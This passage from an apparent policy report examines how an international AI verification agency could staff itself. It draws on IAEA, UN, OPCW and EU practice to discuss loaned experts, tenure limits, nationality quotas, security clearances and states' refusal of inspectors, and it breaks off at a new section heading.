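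Departures to similar institutions deserve particular attention because managers can't blame them on salaries that no public body could match, as they can when an engineer leaves for a lab. At least two people moved from the EU AI Office to the British institute in 2025 to do similar work. Two is a small number, and the safety unit had also recruited someone from the British institute. But a steady flow in one direction would point to something the agency could fix, such as poor access to models or too much paperwork.

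Total headcount can hide a shortage of technical staff. The EU office grew by about 20 people between autumn 2025 and July 2026, but its safety unit stayed at around 40 for much of 2026. An agency that struggled to find engineers could still meet its hiring target with lawyers and project managers, who are easier to recruit. Its governing body should therefore ask how many posts are filled in each technical specialty, such as model evaluation or chip security, and compare that with the number planned.

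## Borrowing experts from governments and companies

An agency that cannot fill its technical posts can ask governments or companies to lend it staff and keep paying their salaries. International bodies have done this for decades, and IAEA inspectors use tools that borrowed engineers helped to build. Loans appeal to member states that do not want to raise their contributions. But an agency that borrows too many experts comes to depend on the few countries able to lend them. The other members may stop seeing it as neutral, a problem that UN members argued about in the 1990s.

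### Four kinds of loan

| | Who pays | Who gives instructions | Usual length | Power to inspect or decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-free expert (IAEA) | A government, usually by reimbursing the IAEA | An IAEA supervisor | Two years | Builds tools and methods; does not inspect |
| Junior professional officer | A government | The agency, as for other staff | One to three years | Junior technical and analytical work |
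| Seconded national expert (EU) | The home employer pays the salary, the EU an allowance | The EU institution | Six months to four years | Cannot manage staff or make commitments |
| Company fellow | The company, directly or through a fund | The host, at least on paper | Often about a year | No general rule |

Experts on loan may still be paid on the UN salary scale. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Cost-Free Experts*, most American cost-free experts have an ordinary fixed-term IAEA contract, and their government reimburses the IAEA for the full cost. They earn the same as other staff at their grade, so this kind of loan saves the agency money but doesn't make the job more attractive to an engineer at a frontier lab. Less often, a government or an organisation in the lending country pays the expert directly, and can then offer more.

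Junior professional officers (JPOs) are at the start of their careers. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Associate NDA Systems Engineer JPO at the IAEA* (2023) advertised a post for someone with a degree and two years' experience, at a tax-free salary of about $74,000. The US State Department was paying, so applicants had to be US citizens. Paying for junior staff gives a country's nationals an advantage in later recruitment. Of the 2,612 JPOs who worked in the UN Secretariat over ten years, 966 went on to staff posts, according to the United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025). About 88% of those 966 came from developed countries.

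Company fellowships have the least settled rules. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies helped pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in US Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Those fellows were not company employees, and an engineer who spent a year at the agency while keeping a job and shares at a lab would have a much stronger conflict of interest. The UN Secretariat's rules for unpaid staff, *Gratis personnel* (1999), cover people lent by a government "or other entity", so they seem to let a company lend staff on the same terms as a state.

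### How an AI engineer reaches the IAEA

The IAEA's Department of Safeguards, which carries out nuclear inspections, gets its cost-free experts through member state support programmes. Each programme offers the department money, equipment or people for work that the regular budget does not cover. The International Safeguards Project Office (ISPO) at Brookhaven runs the American programme, mostly with State Department money.

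In 2025 the department asked for an AI engineer at grade P-3, one grade below an experienced specialist. The IAEA's job description, *Artificial Intelligence Engineer*, covers fine-tuning open-source language models and building search tools for safeguards information, all on the IAEA's own computers, but no inspections. Applicants need five years' experience with AI. Knowledge of models "such as GPT-4, BERT, LLaMA, Mistral" is an advantage, though this list was already behind the field, since BERT dates from 2018.

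The IAEA defines a job of this kind and the US programme decides whether to accept it. ISPO then advertises the post, screens the applicants and sends the IAEA those it approves. The IAEA interviews them, picks one and prepares an offer. Borrowing an expert can take as long as hiring one. The AI engineer's post was requested in 2025, and by autumn 2026 it had reached the offer stage but nobody had started work.

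Once in Vienna, the engineer will report to an IAEA team leader, agree a detailed work plan and write quarterly progress reports. The United States pays for the post but does not direct the daily work. It has more influence over which jobs are created. An ISPO job advertisement includes the duty of checking that IAEA requests fit the American programme's mission and objectives. A request that does not fit may have to wait for another donor.

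Some loans also bring donors closer to the agency's planning. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2021 that the State Department intended to pay for a senior cost-free expert to help with planning across the IAEA's nuclear security division. That seems harder to defend than paying for a software engineer, because planning determines what everyone else works on.

The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 24 support programmes. The European Commission runs one and states run the other 23, including Argentina, Brazil, China, Russia and South Africa as well as the richer Western countries. According to GAO, the American programme gave $31 million in cash and in-kind support for more than 100 requests in 2022, on top of the $105 million that the United States paid into the IAEA's regular budget.

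Cost-free experts are hard to count because the IAEA leaves them out of its staff statistics. The American list showed four posts in autumn 2026, one still open to applicants. The figures for junior officers are more complete. According to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), states paid for 57 of them in the two years to June 2025, when the agency had 1,136 regular professional staff. Sixteen states have agreements to send junior officers, none of them in Africa or Latin America.

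The IAEA does not use voluntary contributions to pay inspectors' salaries, according to a GAO study reported by the trade newsletter WTTL, so no donor can pay for the people who decide whether a state's declarations are true. This also means the inspectorate can't grow faster than a budget that members have long held flat in real terms. In June 2025 the agency had 199 vacancies among its 1,335 regular professional posts, 55 more than two years earlier, and it blamed tight budgets for delays in recruitment. Donors can, however, pay for new tools, and AI tools for analysis are among the 17 capabilities for which the department most wants outside help.

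### The dispute over gratis personnel

Governments had long lent the UN Secretariat "gratis personnel" for technical assistance projects. In the 1990s, as money ran short and new missions began, managers also used them for everyday work. According to a United Nations (1997) press release, the gratis personnel in October 1996 included 141 military officers in peacekeeping, 112 people in the commission that was disarming Iraq, and 87 at the war crimes tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. About 80% of all gratis personnel came from developed countries.

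The UN had 442 people on loan in total, according to the record of a debate in the General Assembly's budget committee (United Nations, 1997). Pakistan's delegate said that 125 of the 143 military officers in the peacekeeping department (87%) were on loan. In effect, a few governments were running part of the UN's work.

Developing countries' main objection was that only governments that could afford to keep an official in New York could lend one. Tanzania's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, said that only one of the 63 people on loan to the tribunals came from the group's 132 members. The UN still owed many of those countries millions of dollars for peacekeeping troops they had supplied. Some of the states most in favor of staff loans were also pressing hardest for budget cuts.

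They also questioned whom the borrowed staff were working for. Most were still employed by their own governments, so the UN Charter's ban on staff taking outside instructions did not bind them, though many had signed agreements with similar duties. The Secretariat mostly accepted governments' nominees without checking their backgrounds. Cuba's delegate said some states wanted to infiltrate the Secretariat and collect sensitive information. Tanzania's delegate complained that some borrowed staff had spoken for the Secretary-General in talks with member states, and that others had an unfair advantage when permanent jobs came up.

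Governments paid about $12.5 million a year in salaries for 124 of the loaned officers, and the UN spent another third of that amount on offices, equipment, travel and support. The UN charged donors 13% towards these costs, but some refused to pay.

The countries that lent staff had a reasonable defence. The American delegate said that ordinary recruitment would have filled the posts too late and put missions at risk. The Dutch delegate, speaking for the EU, said the tribunals' prosecutors could not have done what they did without borrowed lawyers and investigators. Nobody seriously disputed that the work was useful, but Pakistan and Syria argued that the UN would not need borrowed staff if its members paid their dues.

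In September 1997 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 51/243, *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities*, without a vote. Apart from interns and junior officers, the resolution lets the Secretariat borrow people free of charge in only two cases. The Secretariat may borrow people with very specialised expertise that it lacks, once members have approved a budget, or people to give urgent and temporary help with a new or larger task. It may not borrow people to save money or to fill posts meant for staff. The Secretary-General had to phase out the loans that did not qualify and report on the rest every quarter.

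The 1999 rules that carried this out require a department that foresees a need for specialists to tell all member states and give them two months to propose people. A specialist's initial term is up to a year, and at each new budget the department must consider whether it should hire staff for the work instead. Borrowed specialists may not take instructions from their governments or, with a narrow exception, supervise staff. After leaving, they must wait six months before taking a job in the Secretariat, and their duty of secrecy continues indefinitely.

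These rules exempted the Iraq commission, although it was the body most like an AI inspectorate. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to spy on the Iraqi government. Iraq had strong reasons to discredit the inspectors, and it could do so much more easily because they were on loan from governments. At the end of that year the Security Council replaced the commission with UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors as UN staff.

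The UN Secretariat continued to borrow staff after Resolution 51/243. The number of people on the type of loan the resolution restricts almost tripled between 2020–2021 and 2022–2023, mainly because the Secretariat wanted specialised skills such as dealing with improvised explosives. These people now come from 86 countries, up from 45 a decade earlier, so the old complaint that too few countries supply them has lost some force. However, four donors still account for a third of the combined total of these loans and a smaller related group.

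The resolution covers the Secretariat but not separate agencies such as ICAO. At the end of 2024, ICAO had 70 people on free loan from governments, up from 53 two years earlier, in addition to 652 staff, according to ICAO (2025). Over the same period, staff in its established posts fell from 541 to 505. ICAO linked its growing reliance on secondees and consultants to budget constraints, which also led to the Secretariat's problems in New York.

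### Divided loyalty in the EU's rules

The European Commission routinely borrows national officials under rules it adopted in 2008. A seconded national expert stays on the home employer's payroll and usually gets an allowance from the Commission. The initial secondment lasts six months to two years and can be extended to a total of four years, or six in exceptional cases.

The rules forbid these experts to take instructions from their governments and also limit the work they may do. Experts assist Commission officials and may not do a manager's job, even as a stand-in. When acting alone, they may not negotiate for the Commission or commit it to anything. At outside meetings, they normally accompany an official or only observe, unless a director-general has given written permission after checking for conflicts of interest. Experts and their home employers share responsibility for avoiding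 such conflicts.

These rules don't change who decides the expert's next promotion, so an official who expects to return to a ministry in two years still has a reason to please it. The EU keeps borrowed experts away from decisions, which is easier to check than their loyalty. It can do this because it has a large permanent staff to make the decisions, which a new AI agency may lack.

### What borrowed staff could do at an AI agency

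Much of the technical work an AI agency needs involves no judgement about a particular lab. Borrowed engineers could write the software that runs evaluations, develop remote checks on chips, work out how much capability a given amount of computation now produces, or train inspectors. Cost-free experts do similar work in Vienna. The agency's own engineers would have to review the code, because a flaw in a testing tool could hide a dangerous ability in every model tested with it.

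Evaluating a named company's model is more sensitive. A specialist on loan from a national AI institute could help run the tests, as long as a permanent employee of the agency chose the tests and signed the findings. Only the agency's own staff should carry out inspections. A Chinese lab would not readily open its data centre to an engineer on the US government's payroll, nor would an American lab readily admit a Chinese official.

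These cases don't show exactly what share of borrowed staff gives lenders control. In 1997 the UN's budget advisers suggested limiting the proportion of borrowed staff in each unit. The EU objected that some units, including the Iraq commission, could hardly work without them, and the Assembly instead restricted the purposes for which staff could be borrowed. An agency could choose a limit by asking what would happen if its biggest lender recalled all its staff, which the UN's rules allow with a month's notice.

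Suppose the agency has 200 engineers, a fifth of them on loan, and one country supplies half of the loans. If that country recalled its engineers, the agency would lose 20, a tenth of the total, and could continue most testing. If 87% were on loan, as in the peacekeeping department, it would lose 87. A ceiling of about a fifth seems sensible, and it should apply to each technical team, because a recall could leave a chip-security group of six unable to work even if the agency as a whole stayed under the limit. The agency might need more loans in its first two or three years. In that case, its founders should set a date for replacing them with staff, as the UN's rules do for new tasks.

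Few countries have people who know frontier models well, so experts lent to an AI agency would probably come from a narrower group of countries than the staff lent to the UN in 1996. Several delegations suggested that year that donors pay into a trust fund that the UN could use to recruit or sponsor people from any country. An existing fund of this kind had paid for only four people from developing countries. Sponsoring ten P-4 engineers in Vienna would cost about $1.5 million a year in take-home pay alone, which is little for a rich state that wants the agency to look neutral.

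Engineers on loan from labs would bring knowledge that nobody else has, because practice inside the labs changes so quickly. They could explain how companies organise a large training run, and they could test the agency's tamper checks by trying to defeat them. But they should not help evaluate their employer or its competitors, and they should never see a rival's unreleased models, weights or security plans. The agency should also withhold its inspection schedules and its unpublished test questions, since a lab that knew the questions could train its next model to pass. A lifelong duty of secrecy helps less here than it does for a diplomat, because an engineer can't forget a rival's training method on returning to work.

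A lab employee can tell the agency how a proposed threshold would work in practice but should not draft it, because a slight change in the number could exempt the employer's next model. It would be safer for companies to give money instead of lending staff, and let the agency choose whom to hire. The IAEA is looking into a fund that could accept money, services and equipment from private companies for innovation projects. A similar fund would still leave the AI agency dependent on company money, and its members would need to see the terms. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2025), which audits UN bodies, found that governing bodies often see little of the donor agreements that managers accept.

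## Deciding how long technical staff may stay

If only the agency's own employees may inspect and sign findings, it has to keep them long enough to become good at the work. Its founders can offer career posts, which last until retirement, or fixed terms, after which people leave however well they have done. The two bodies most like an AI inspectorate, the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), chose fixed terms with a normal limit of seven years but let some people stay longer.

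### The IAEA's rotation policy

Article VII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, sets the principle that the agency's permanent staff "shall be kept to a minimum", but does not specify how many years staff may stay. Under the same article, the Board of Governors makes the detailed employment regulations within general rules approved by the full membership, so members can lengthen or shorten terms without amending the treaty. An AI agency would benefit from the same flexibility, because its founders may well choose the wrong term length at first.

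The seven years come from the IAEA's rotation policy. Professional staff typically start on a three-year contract and "normally" serve no more than seven years, according to the IAEA's *Professional staff*, a page for job applicants. The agency's two main reasons are that member states get their nationals back with new expertise and that the IAEA gets a steady supply of fresh knowledge at every level.

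Many people seem to stay longer than seven years. The IAEA's 2025 staffing report gives no figure for this, but its turnover data allow a rough estimate. In the two years to June 2025, 249 regular professional staff left, or about 125 a year out of some 1,160. A strict seven-year limit would remove at least a seventh of them, about 166 people, in an average year. At the actual rate, the average stay is more than nine years. Uneven past hiring could distort this estimate, but it suggests that the word "normally" allows many exceptions.

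### What departures cost

The IAEA takes six to nine months on average to process a vacancy after applications close, and recruits then need training. Its 2025 vacancy notice, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*, required new inspectors to be continuously available for a six-month course. Replacing an inspector therefore usually takes at least a year from the closing date to the end of the course.

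Analysts keep learning after the course. Each IAEA analyst follows a set of countries and updates the open-source files on them for roughly annual reviews (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). An analyst who left after three years would have seen about three reviews of the same country. At an AI agency, the person following a lab would need to notice that, two years earlier, it had quietly changed how it ran a safety test, and a newcomer would have to find that in the files.

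The best-known warning about lost expertise at the IAEA is in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), which said the agency faced "a looming human capital crisis" because so many inspectors and safeguards managers would retire within five years. The Arms Control Association's *GAO Calls for IAEA Improvements* reported that the agency made staff retire at 62 and would lose more than half of its senior inspectors in those five years, while fewer people were looking for nuclear jobs and employers were competing hard for them. GAO urged the State Department to work with the IAEA on changing the personnel practices that made it hard to recruit and keep safeguards staff. A State Department official later told GAO that there was consensus on raising the retirement age.

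The IAEA still loses many specialists to retirement. Of the 78 professionals due to retire between 2025 and 2027, 30 work in the safeguards department. But the auditors no longer emphasize tenure in their warnings. The summary of GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024) lists tight budgets, the growth of nuclear power and new types of reactor as pressures on inspections, and does not mention length of service. An AI agency would probably have a younger staff, so it would lose people mainly to other employers and to its own limit on how long they may stay.

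The experience of former staff only partly supports the IAEA's claim that countries benefit when their nationals return. Brookhaven National Laboratory interviewed Americans who had come home from the IAEA and found that most had returned smoothly and few had left the field, but several were annoyed that their new jobs made so little use of what they knew about safeguards. Rotation spreads expertise only if employers at home use it. National AI institutes might make better use of returning evaluators, since they already run the kind of tests those evaluators would know.

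### The OPCW's growing list of exceptions

The OPCW, which inspects chemical plants and the destruction of chemical weapons, calls itself a "non-career organisation". Its seven-year limit on service covers nearly all professional staff except those in language services. Its members have been making exceptions to the limit for over twenty years. In 2011 they revised one exception and described the power to extend contracts as "a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent" (OPCW, 2011). In 2014 they allowed the OPCW to rehire former inspectors, and they have since renewed that permission four times.

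Three exceptions now apply:

| Exception | Extra service allowed | Limit on posts at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a contract | Up to three years, one year at a time | 10 |
| Rehiring a former inspector | Up to three years, after a break | 20% of inspector posts |
| Rehiring other former staff | One more seven-year term, normally after three years away | 20 |

The limit's effects are clearest among inspectors. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) reports that 35 inspectors reached the end of their terms in 2023, and that 21 of them led inspection teams. The juniors who might have replaced them had done fewer inspections than usual because of the pandemic. Members called rehiring "a critical operational requirement", but the same decision describes it as exceptional and allows it only when no other qualified candidate is available. The OPCW has needed this interim measure for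 twelve years, so its limit is probably wrong for inspectors.

An AI agency could face the same shortage of practice. Inspectors gain little experience from years in a post if there is little to inspect. In Belfield's plan, trial inspections of data centres come last, so inspectors hired at the start could use up much of a seven-year term before carrying out a real inspection. It would be better to hire most of them shortly before the trials.

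The OPCW's members also found their own rule hard to change. *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) describes how they discussed extensions and rehiring between 2020 and 2022, and again in 2023. The vast majority of delegations wanted modest changes. Some opposed rehiring former staff because it might further disadvantage regions that already had few people in the secretariat. Members therefore allowed only the extensions in 2023 (OPCW, 2023). They accepted the wider rehiring rule in 2025, about five years after the talks began, and will review it in 2027 (OPCW, 2025).

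### Arguments for and against rotation

The objection from under-represented regions is also one of the better arguments for rotation. Posts that never fall vacant stay with the countries whose nationals filled them first. In the two years to June 2025, 46% of the IAEA's new professional appointments went to people from developing countries, who made up 35% of the existing staff. The IAEA's members have asked its head to use both retirements and rotation to recruit from countries with few or no staff. Rotation may matter even more for an AI agency, since its first engineers would probably come from the few countries with frontier labs.

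Rotation can also prevent entrenchment. Someone who has examined the same company for ten years may trust its engineers too readily, or may defend a test because they designed it. The agency could prevent much of this by having staff examine a different company every two or three years, and it would lose less knowledge than by dismissing them.

Managers are among the strongest critics of strict limits. The head of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which also limits service, argued in the *Report of the Director General Staff Tenure Policy* that the rules left the agency "very vulnerable" to losing institutional knowledge and competent people. Such complaints are expected, because managers usually want more freedom over contracts, and they do not show whether the work got worse. The OPCW's evidence is stronger because its member states, who had written the limit, repeatedly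 agreed to loosen it.

A fixed end date also changes how people behave before they leave. An evaluator who starts looking for the next job a year ahead spends a third of a three-year term looking, but only a seventh of a seven-year term. The most likely employers are the companies whose models the evaluator is testing, so rules on later jobs matter more when terms are short.

### A model with 200 posts

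A simple calculation shows how much the choice of limit matters. Suppose an agency has 200 technical posts and fills each one as soon as it falls vacant. Suppose also that staff leave of their own accord at a rate of 10% a year, whether they are new or experienced. The IAEA loses about 11% a year for all reasons together, so this assumes that engineers with offers from labs are harder to keep. If q is the rate at which people quit and L is the limit in years, then

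average stay = (1 − e^(−qL)) / q

and yearly departures are 200 divided by the average stay. With q at 0.1, the results are:

| Limit | Departures, and recruits needed, per year | Average time served so far | Staff in their first six months | Staff with over five years' service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 77 | 1.4 years | 38 | 0 |
| 7 years | 40 | 3.1 years | 19 | 44 |
| 15 years | 26 | 5.7 years | 13 | 99 |

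About 20 people a year quit regardless of the limit. A three-year limit forces out another 57 a year, a seven-year limit another 20 and a fifteen-year limit another 6. Under a three-year limit, the agency would have to recruit about 77 people a year. That is about twice the number who work in the EU AI Office's safety unit, which took more than two years to reach its present size. If training took six months, as it does at the IAEA, almost a fifth of the technical staff would be in training at any given time.

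A longer limit helps less when more people quit. If 20% of staff quit each year, the agency would need 53 recruits a year under a seven-year limit and 42 under a fifteen-year limit. Halving the quit rate while keeping the seven-year limit would reduce the number to 40. An agency that loses engineers that quickly should therefore work first on pay, access to models and the other things that make people leave.

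These figures describe a long-established agency. A new one has a worse problem because it hires most of its staff at once. If all 200 started in the same year under a seven-year limit, and a tenth quit each year, about 99 would remain after seven years and have to leave together. They would include most of the people who had designed the tests and negotiated the first inspections. The simplest remedy is to give the founding staff terms of different lengths, perhaps from four to ten years, so that they leave at different times.

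### When knowledge ages in months

The need for fresh knowledge seems a stronger reason to rotate staff in AI than in nuclear inspection, but limiting terms to several years does little to meet it. At the rate METR currently reports, the length of tasks that models can complete would double ten times during a three-year term. An engineer who learned nothing new would be out of date long before the term ended, and the agency could not shorten terms to six months without constantly recruiting. It has to keep staff up to date while they work there, by giving them new models to test and time for research, and perhaps by lending them to national institutes for a few months.

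Some knowledge also stays useful much longer than knowledge of the latest model. To see what has changed, staff need to know how a company laid out its data centres, which tests gave misleading results and why the agency accepted a particular explanation three years ago. Good records preserve some of this, but a new inspector will not learn from a database which unanswered questions were worth pursuing. The OPCW asks rehired inspectors to pass on what they know through mentoring as well as technical databases.

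The OPCW's three-year break before rehiring would work badly for AI evaluators. A chemical weapons inspector can probably return after three years because most of the chemistry will be the same. An AI evaluator who spent three years outside the field would have to relearn much of it, and one who spent that time at a lab would return with a conflict of interest. Extending a good evaluator's contract is simpler than letting them leave and rehiring them later.

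One limit for everyone therefore makes little sense. A reasonable starting point would be:

| Role | Term | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluators | Three years, renewable once | Many will not want to leave research for longer, and their skills need regular checking |
| Data-centre inspectors and chip specialists | Five years, renewable once | Training is long and judgement comes from repeated inspections |
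| Keepers of test methods and records | Fifteen years | Results have to stay comparable from year to year |
| Lawyers | Fifteen years or a career post | Treaty terms and past rulings can matter for decades |

Suppose 100 of the 200 technical posts are for evaluators, 70 for inspectors and chip specialists, and 30 for keepers of methods and records. If everyone who wanted a renewal got one and 10% quit each year, the agency would need about 37 recruits a year, and its staff would have served 3.7 years on average. Both figures are slightly better than under a uniform seven-year limit. More importantly, most of the long-serving staff would be in the jobs where long service helps.

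Under renewable terms, an evaluator whose contract ends in six months may hesitate to sign a finding that will anger a powerful member state, if that state can influence the renewal. The agency could reduce this risk by deciding on renewals at least a year before a contract ends, using a practical test of current skills and a review by senior technical staff, and by barring governments from commenting on individual cases. If members would not agree to stay out of individual renewals, a single six-year term would be safer for evaluators, even though the agency would have to keep some whose skills were out of date.

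## Nationality limits: geographic distribution and security clearance

The agency's members will care which countries its engineers come from. Most states want some of their own nationals on the staff of any body that makes rules for them. States and companies also want as few foreigners as possible to see their secrets. Brundage thinks an AI agency would need a highly international staff to be trusted, but the governments that host frontier labs may regard such a staff as a security risk.

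### How the UN shares out posts

Article 101(3) of the UN Charter makes "the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity" the "paramount consideration" in hiring, but also requires the UN to pay "due regard" to recruiting from as many countries as possible. Article VII.D of the IAEA's Statute is almost identical, but also requires the agency to consider how much each member contributes. Neither text reserves a post for any country, so a manager can still choose the best candidate even if that person's country already has plenty of staff.

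The UN General Assembly has turned the principle into numbers, using a formula explained in the United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018). The UN counts the professional posts in its regular budget, leaves out translators and a few other groups, and rounds down to the nearest hundred. It divides 40% of these posts equally among its 193 members, 5% by population and 55% by contributions to the budget. If B is the number of posts, p a country's share of world population and c its share of the budget, then

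target = B × (0.40/193 + 0.05p + 0.55c)

The desirable range normally runs from 15% below the target to 15% above it, and small states get a wider margin.

For the United States at the end of 2024, B was 5,100. It got 10.6 posts for belonging to the UN, as every member did, 10.8 for having 4.2% of the world's population, and 617.1 for paying 22% of the budget. These add up to a target of 638.5, with a range of about 543 to 734. The United Nations' *Состав Секретариата* (2025), the Russian edition of the annual staffing report, lists the United States as 113 people below the bottom of its range, so about 430 Americans held these posts.

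The ranges guide recruitment but are not binding, and many countries fall outside them. At the end of 2024, 17 members had nobody in these posts, 31 had fewer people than their range and 22 had more. A year later, 10% of members still had nobody, according to UN-Habitat (2026). Part of the reason is that few people from the countries with no staff apply. The average vacancy attracted 175 applications, only about one of them from those countries.

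Several countries with strong AI research have too few nationals on staff. China was 258 people short and Japan 122, and Germany, Israel, Singapore and South Korea were also below their ranges. The United Arab Emirates should have had at least 20 people and had none. The IAEA, which compares regions by their budget contributions, found the Far East 52 people short and North America 31. Its regular professional staff included 98 Americans and 39 Chinese, compared with 62 Austrians. In those organisations, distribution rules would encourage managers to hire from several of the places where an AI agency would look first.

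### Where the researchers are

A new agency would start with no such shortfalls, and the formula could restrict its hiring much more. The table applies the formula to 200 technical posts, assuming that all UN members join and pay their 2025 shares of the UN budget. It compares the result with The Economist's analysis of 600 randomly chosen papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. The data do not record citizenship, so the table uses the country of each researcher's first degree instead.

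| Posts out of 200 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Target under the UN formula | 25 | 24 |
| If posts matched where researchers work | 64 | 74 |
| If posts matched where they took a first degree | 24 | 100 |

The American target looks far too low compared with the share of researchers who work in the United States, but about right compared with the share who come from there, because so many researchers in the country come from abroad. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions took their first degree in China, and about as many took theirs in the United States. An Indian or French engineer hired from a lab in San Francisco would count towards India's or France's target, so the agency could recruit heavily from American labs and still employ fairly few Americans.

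Chinese researchers in the United States would be especially useful, since many could work with developers in both countries. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 leading researchers with Chinese first degrees who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Of these, 87 were still at American institutions, 41 of them in companies. Such researchers might also have the most trouble getting access to secrets. Sheehan and Zhuang describe years of visa delays and suspicion in the United States, and the Chinese government may be just as wary of someone who has spent a decade at an American company.

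Most people with inside knowledge of Chinese models are in China. By 2025, 68% of NeurIPS authors with first degrees from Chinese universities were working there, up from about a third in 2019. The Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers named on the main papers by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, and found that more than half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. The agency would have to recruit such people in China, and probably could not do so if the Chinese government objected.

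Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who understands frontier models. The Economist notes that Chinese academics have stronger reasons to publish at NeurIPS, while many of the best American researchers work in labs that publish little. It checked 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, not all of them researchers, and found that 15% had a Chinese degree. Half is therefore probably too high an estimate of China's share of the people the agency needs, but even a quarter would be twice what the formula allows.

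Poorer regions have the opposite problem. The NeurIPS sample included two researchers working in Africa and nine in Latin America. The formula would give Africa's 54 states about 25 of the 200 posts, as many as the United States would get, and almost all of them would come from the equal shares. Africans with the right skills work in many countries, and 25 is not a large number to recruit, but the agency could not expect to fill that many evaluation jobs from the continent itself in its first few years.

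The UN leaves language posts out of its geographic count and fills them through competitive examinations open to every nationality. An AI agency could do the same for model evaluators and apply the formula to everyone else. Poorer members would object that they were getting the administrative jobs while rich countries wrote the findings. The IAEA's members have asked for more staff from developing countries in senior posts and in those needing special skills. An exemption that ended after, say, seven years would be easier to accept, especially if the agency also paid to train evaluators from countries that had none.

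### Why an agency cannot issue clearances

A security clearance is a government's judgement that it can trust someone with its secrets. Officials check police, financial and intelligence records that an international agency has no right to search, and national law punishes anyone who breaks that trust. The agency can investigate its own recruits, but no government has to accept the result.

NATO relies on a national authority in each employee's own country to do the security checks and issue a certificate. NATO then gives access to classified information to people who need it for their work. The other allies accept the certificate because they have agreed on common standards. NATO hires only nationals of member states, much as the EU AI Office hires only EU citizens. An AI agency that included both the United States and China could use the same procedure, but neither country is likely to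 accept the other's certificates.

Euratom, the EU countries' nuclear community, also leaves vetting to the person's home state. Article 194 of its treaty requires officials to keep secrets even after they leave. It also requires each member to treat a leak as a breach of its own secrecy laws and to prosecute if another member or the European Commission asks, an arrangement that works among countries that trust one another's courts.

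The IAEA is a closer model, because its inspectors come from rival states and it does not depend on national clearances. Its model inspection agreement limits the agency to the minimum information it needs and forbids it to pass on what it learns, with narrow exceptions. If a design is especially sensitive, the state can keep the documents on its own premises and let inspectors read them there. Krawec suggests that AI developers could file lists of their data-centre hardware privately with a verification body, as states file nuclear declarations with the IAEA.

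That would probably work for counting chips. An inspector can count processors without learning what they compute, just as one can weigh uranium without learning how enrichment centrifuges work. But an evaluator who spends weeks looking for a model's dangerous abilities will learn much more about how the company built it. The weights, the most valuable secret, are files that a thief could copy, so one leak might give away the whole model.

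### When a state refuses an inspector

Governments can also control who sees their secrets by refusing individual inspectors. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the agency proposes names and the state may object, at once or years later, without giving a reason. The agency must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the head of the agency can refer the matter to the Board of Governors. Under a later protocol, which most members have accepted, a state that doesn't object within three months is considered to have accepted the inspector.

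In September 2023 Iran used this right to withdraw its acceptance of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said they made up about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran and had unique knowledge of enrichment. Iran did not break its agreement by objecting, but the IAEA could not quickly replace what those inspectors knew, however many others it had.

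The OPCW gives states less power to refuse inspectors. A country accepts anyone on the list of inspectors whom it does not reject within 30 days. It can object later, but once it has been told of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team. Under Euratom, the Commission must consult a country before sending an inspector there for the first time, but the country has no veto.

An AI agency would need something close to the OPCW's rule. If the United States refused every Chinese inspector and China every American one, each would exclude about an eighth of a technical staff recruited under the UN formula. The agency could work around that, but if China also refused inspectors from Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and the six largest contributors in western Europe, it would exclude about a third of the staff, and probably a larger share of those who had worked on frontier models.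 The treaty could let each state reject a fixed proportion of the inspectors in each specialty, perhaps 15%, and require the agency to publish the totals. The two rivals could then refuse each other's nationals but not those of whole alliances.

### The spying dispute in Iraq

Governments that refuse inspectors often say they are keeping out spies, and Iraq had some grounds for saying so about UNSCOM, the UN commission that disarmed it in the 1990s. UNSCOM needed intelligence because Iraq was hiding parts of its weapons programmes. Governments supplied photographs and tips, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for the commission. From 1996 UNSCOM also listened to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how officials kept material away from inspectors. According to Scott Ritter, an American inspector closely involved in this work, it relied on help from American, British and Israeli intelligence.

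Ritter resigned in August 1998 and said that the United States had taken over the eavesdropping and was sharing little of what it collected. In early 1999, newspapers cited unnamed American officials who said that US agents had worked under cover on inspection teams. The Washington Post also reported that Americans had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had not told UNSCOM.

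Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM at the time, denied that it had spied for anyone. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had pushed for information outside UNSCOM's mandate, including on Saddam Hussein's movements. The eavesdropping on Iraq's concealment efforts is well established. Some spying for the United States' own purposes is also well established, based on accounts from unnamed American officials. No public UN inquiry settled who had approved the spying or whether it helped the United States and Britain choose targets for their air strikes of December 1998.

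Putting inspectors on the UN payroll, as the Security Council did with UNSCOM's successor, makes it clearer whom they work for, but it would not have revealed a hidden antenna. In 1999 a panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors. An AI agency would need the same rule, since it would depend on governments for tips about undeclared data centres. It should also buy its own equipment and have engineers from several countries take samples apart, because a device that monitors chips inside a rival's data centre would be a good place to hide a transmitter.

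### Access to rival countries' labs

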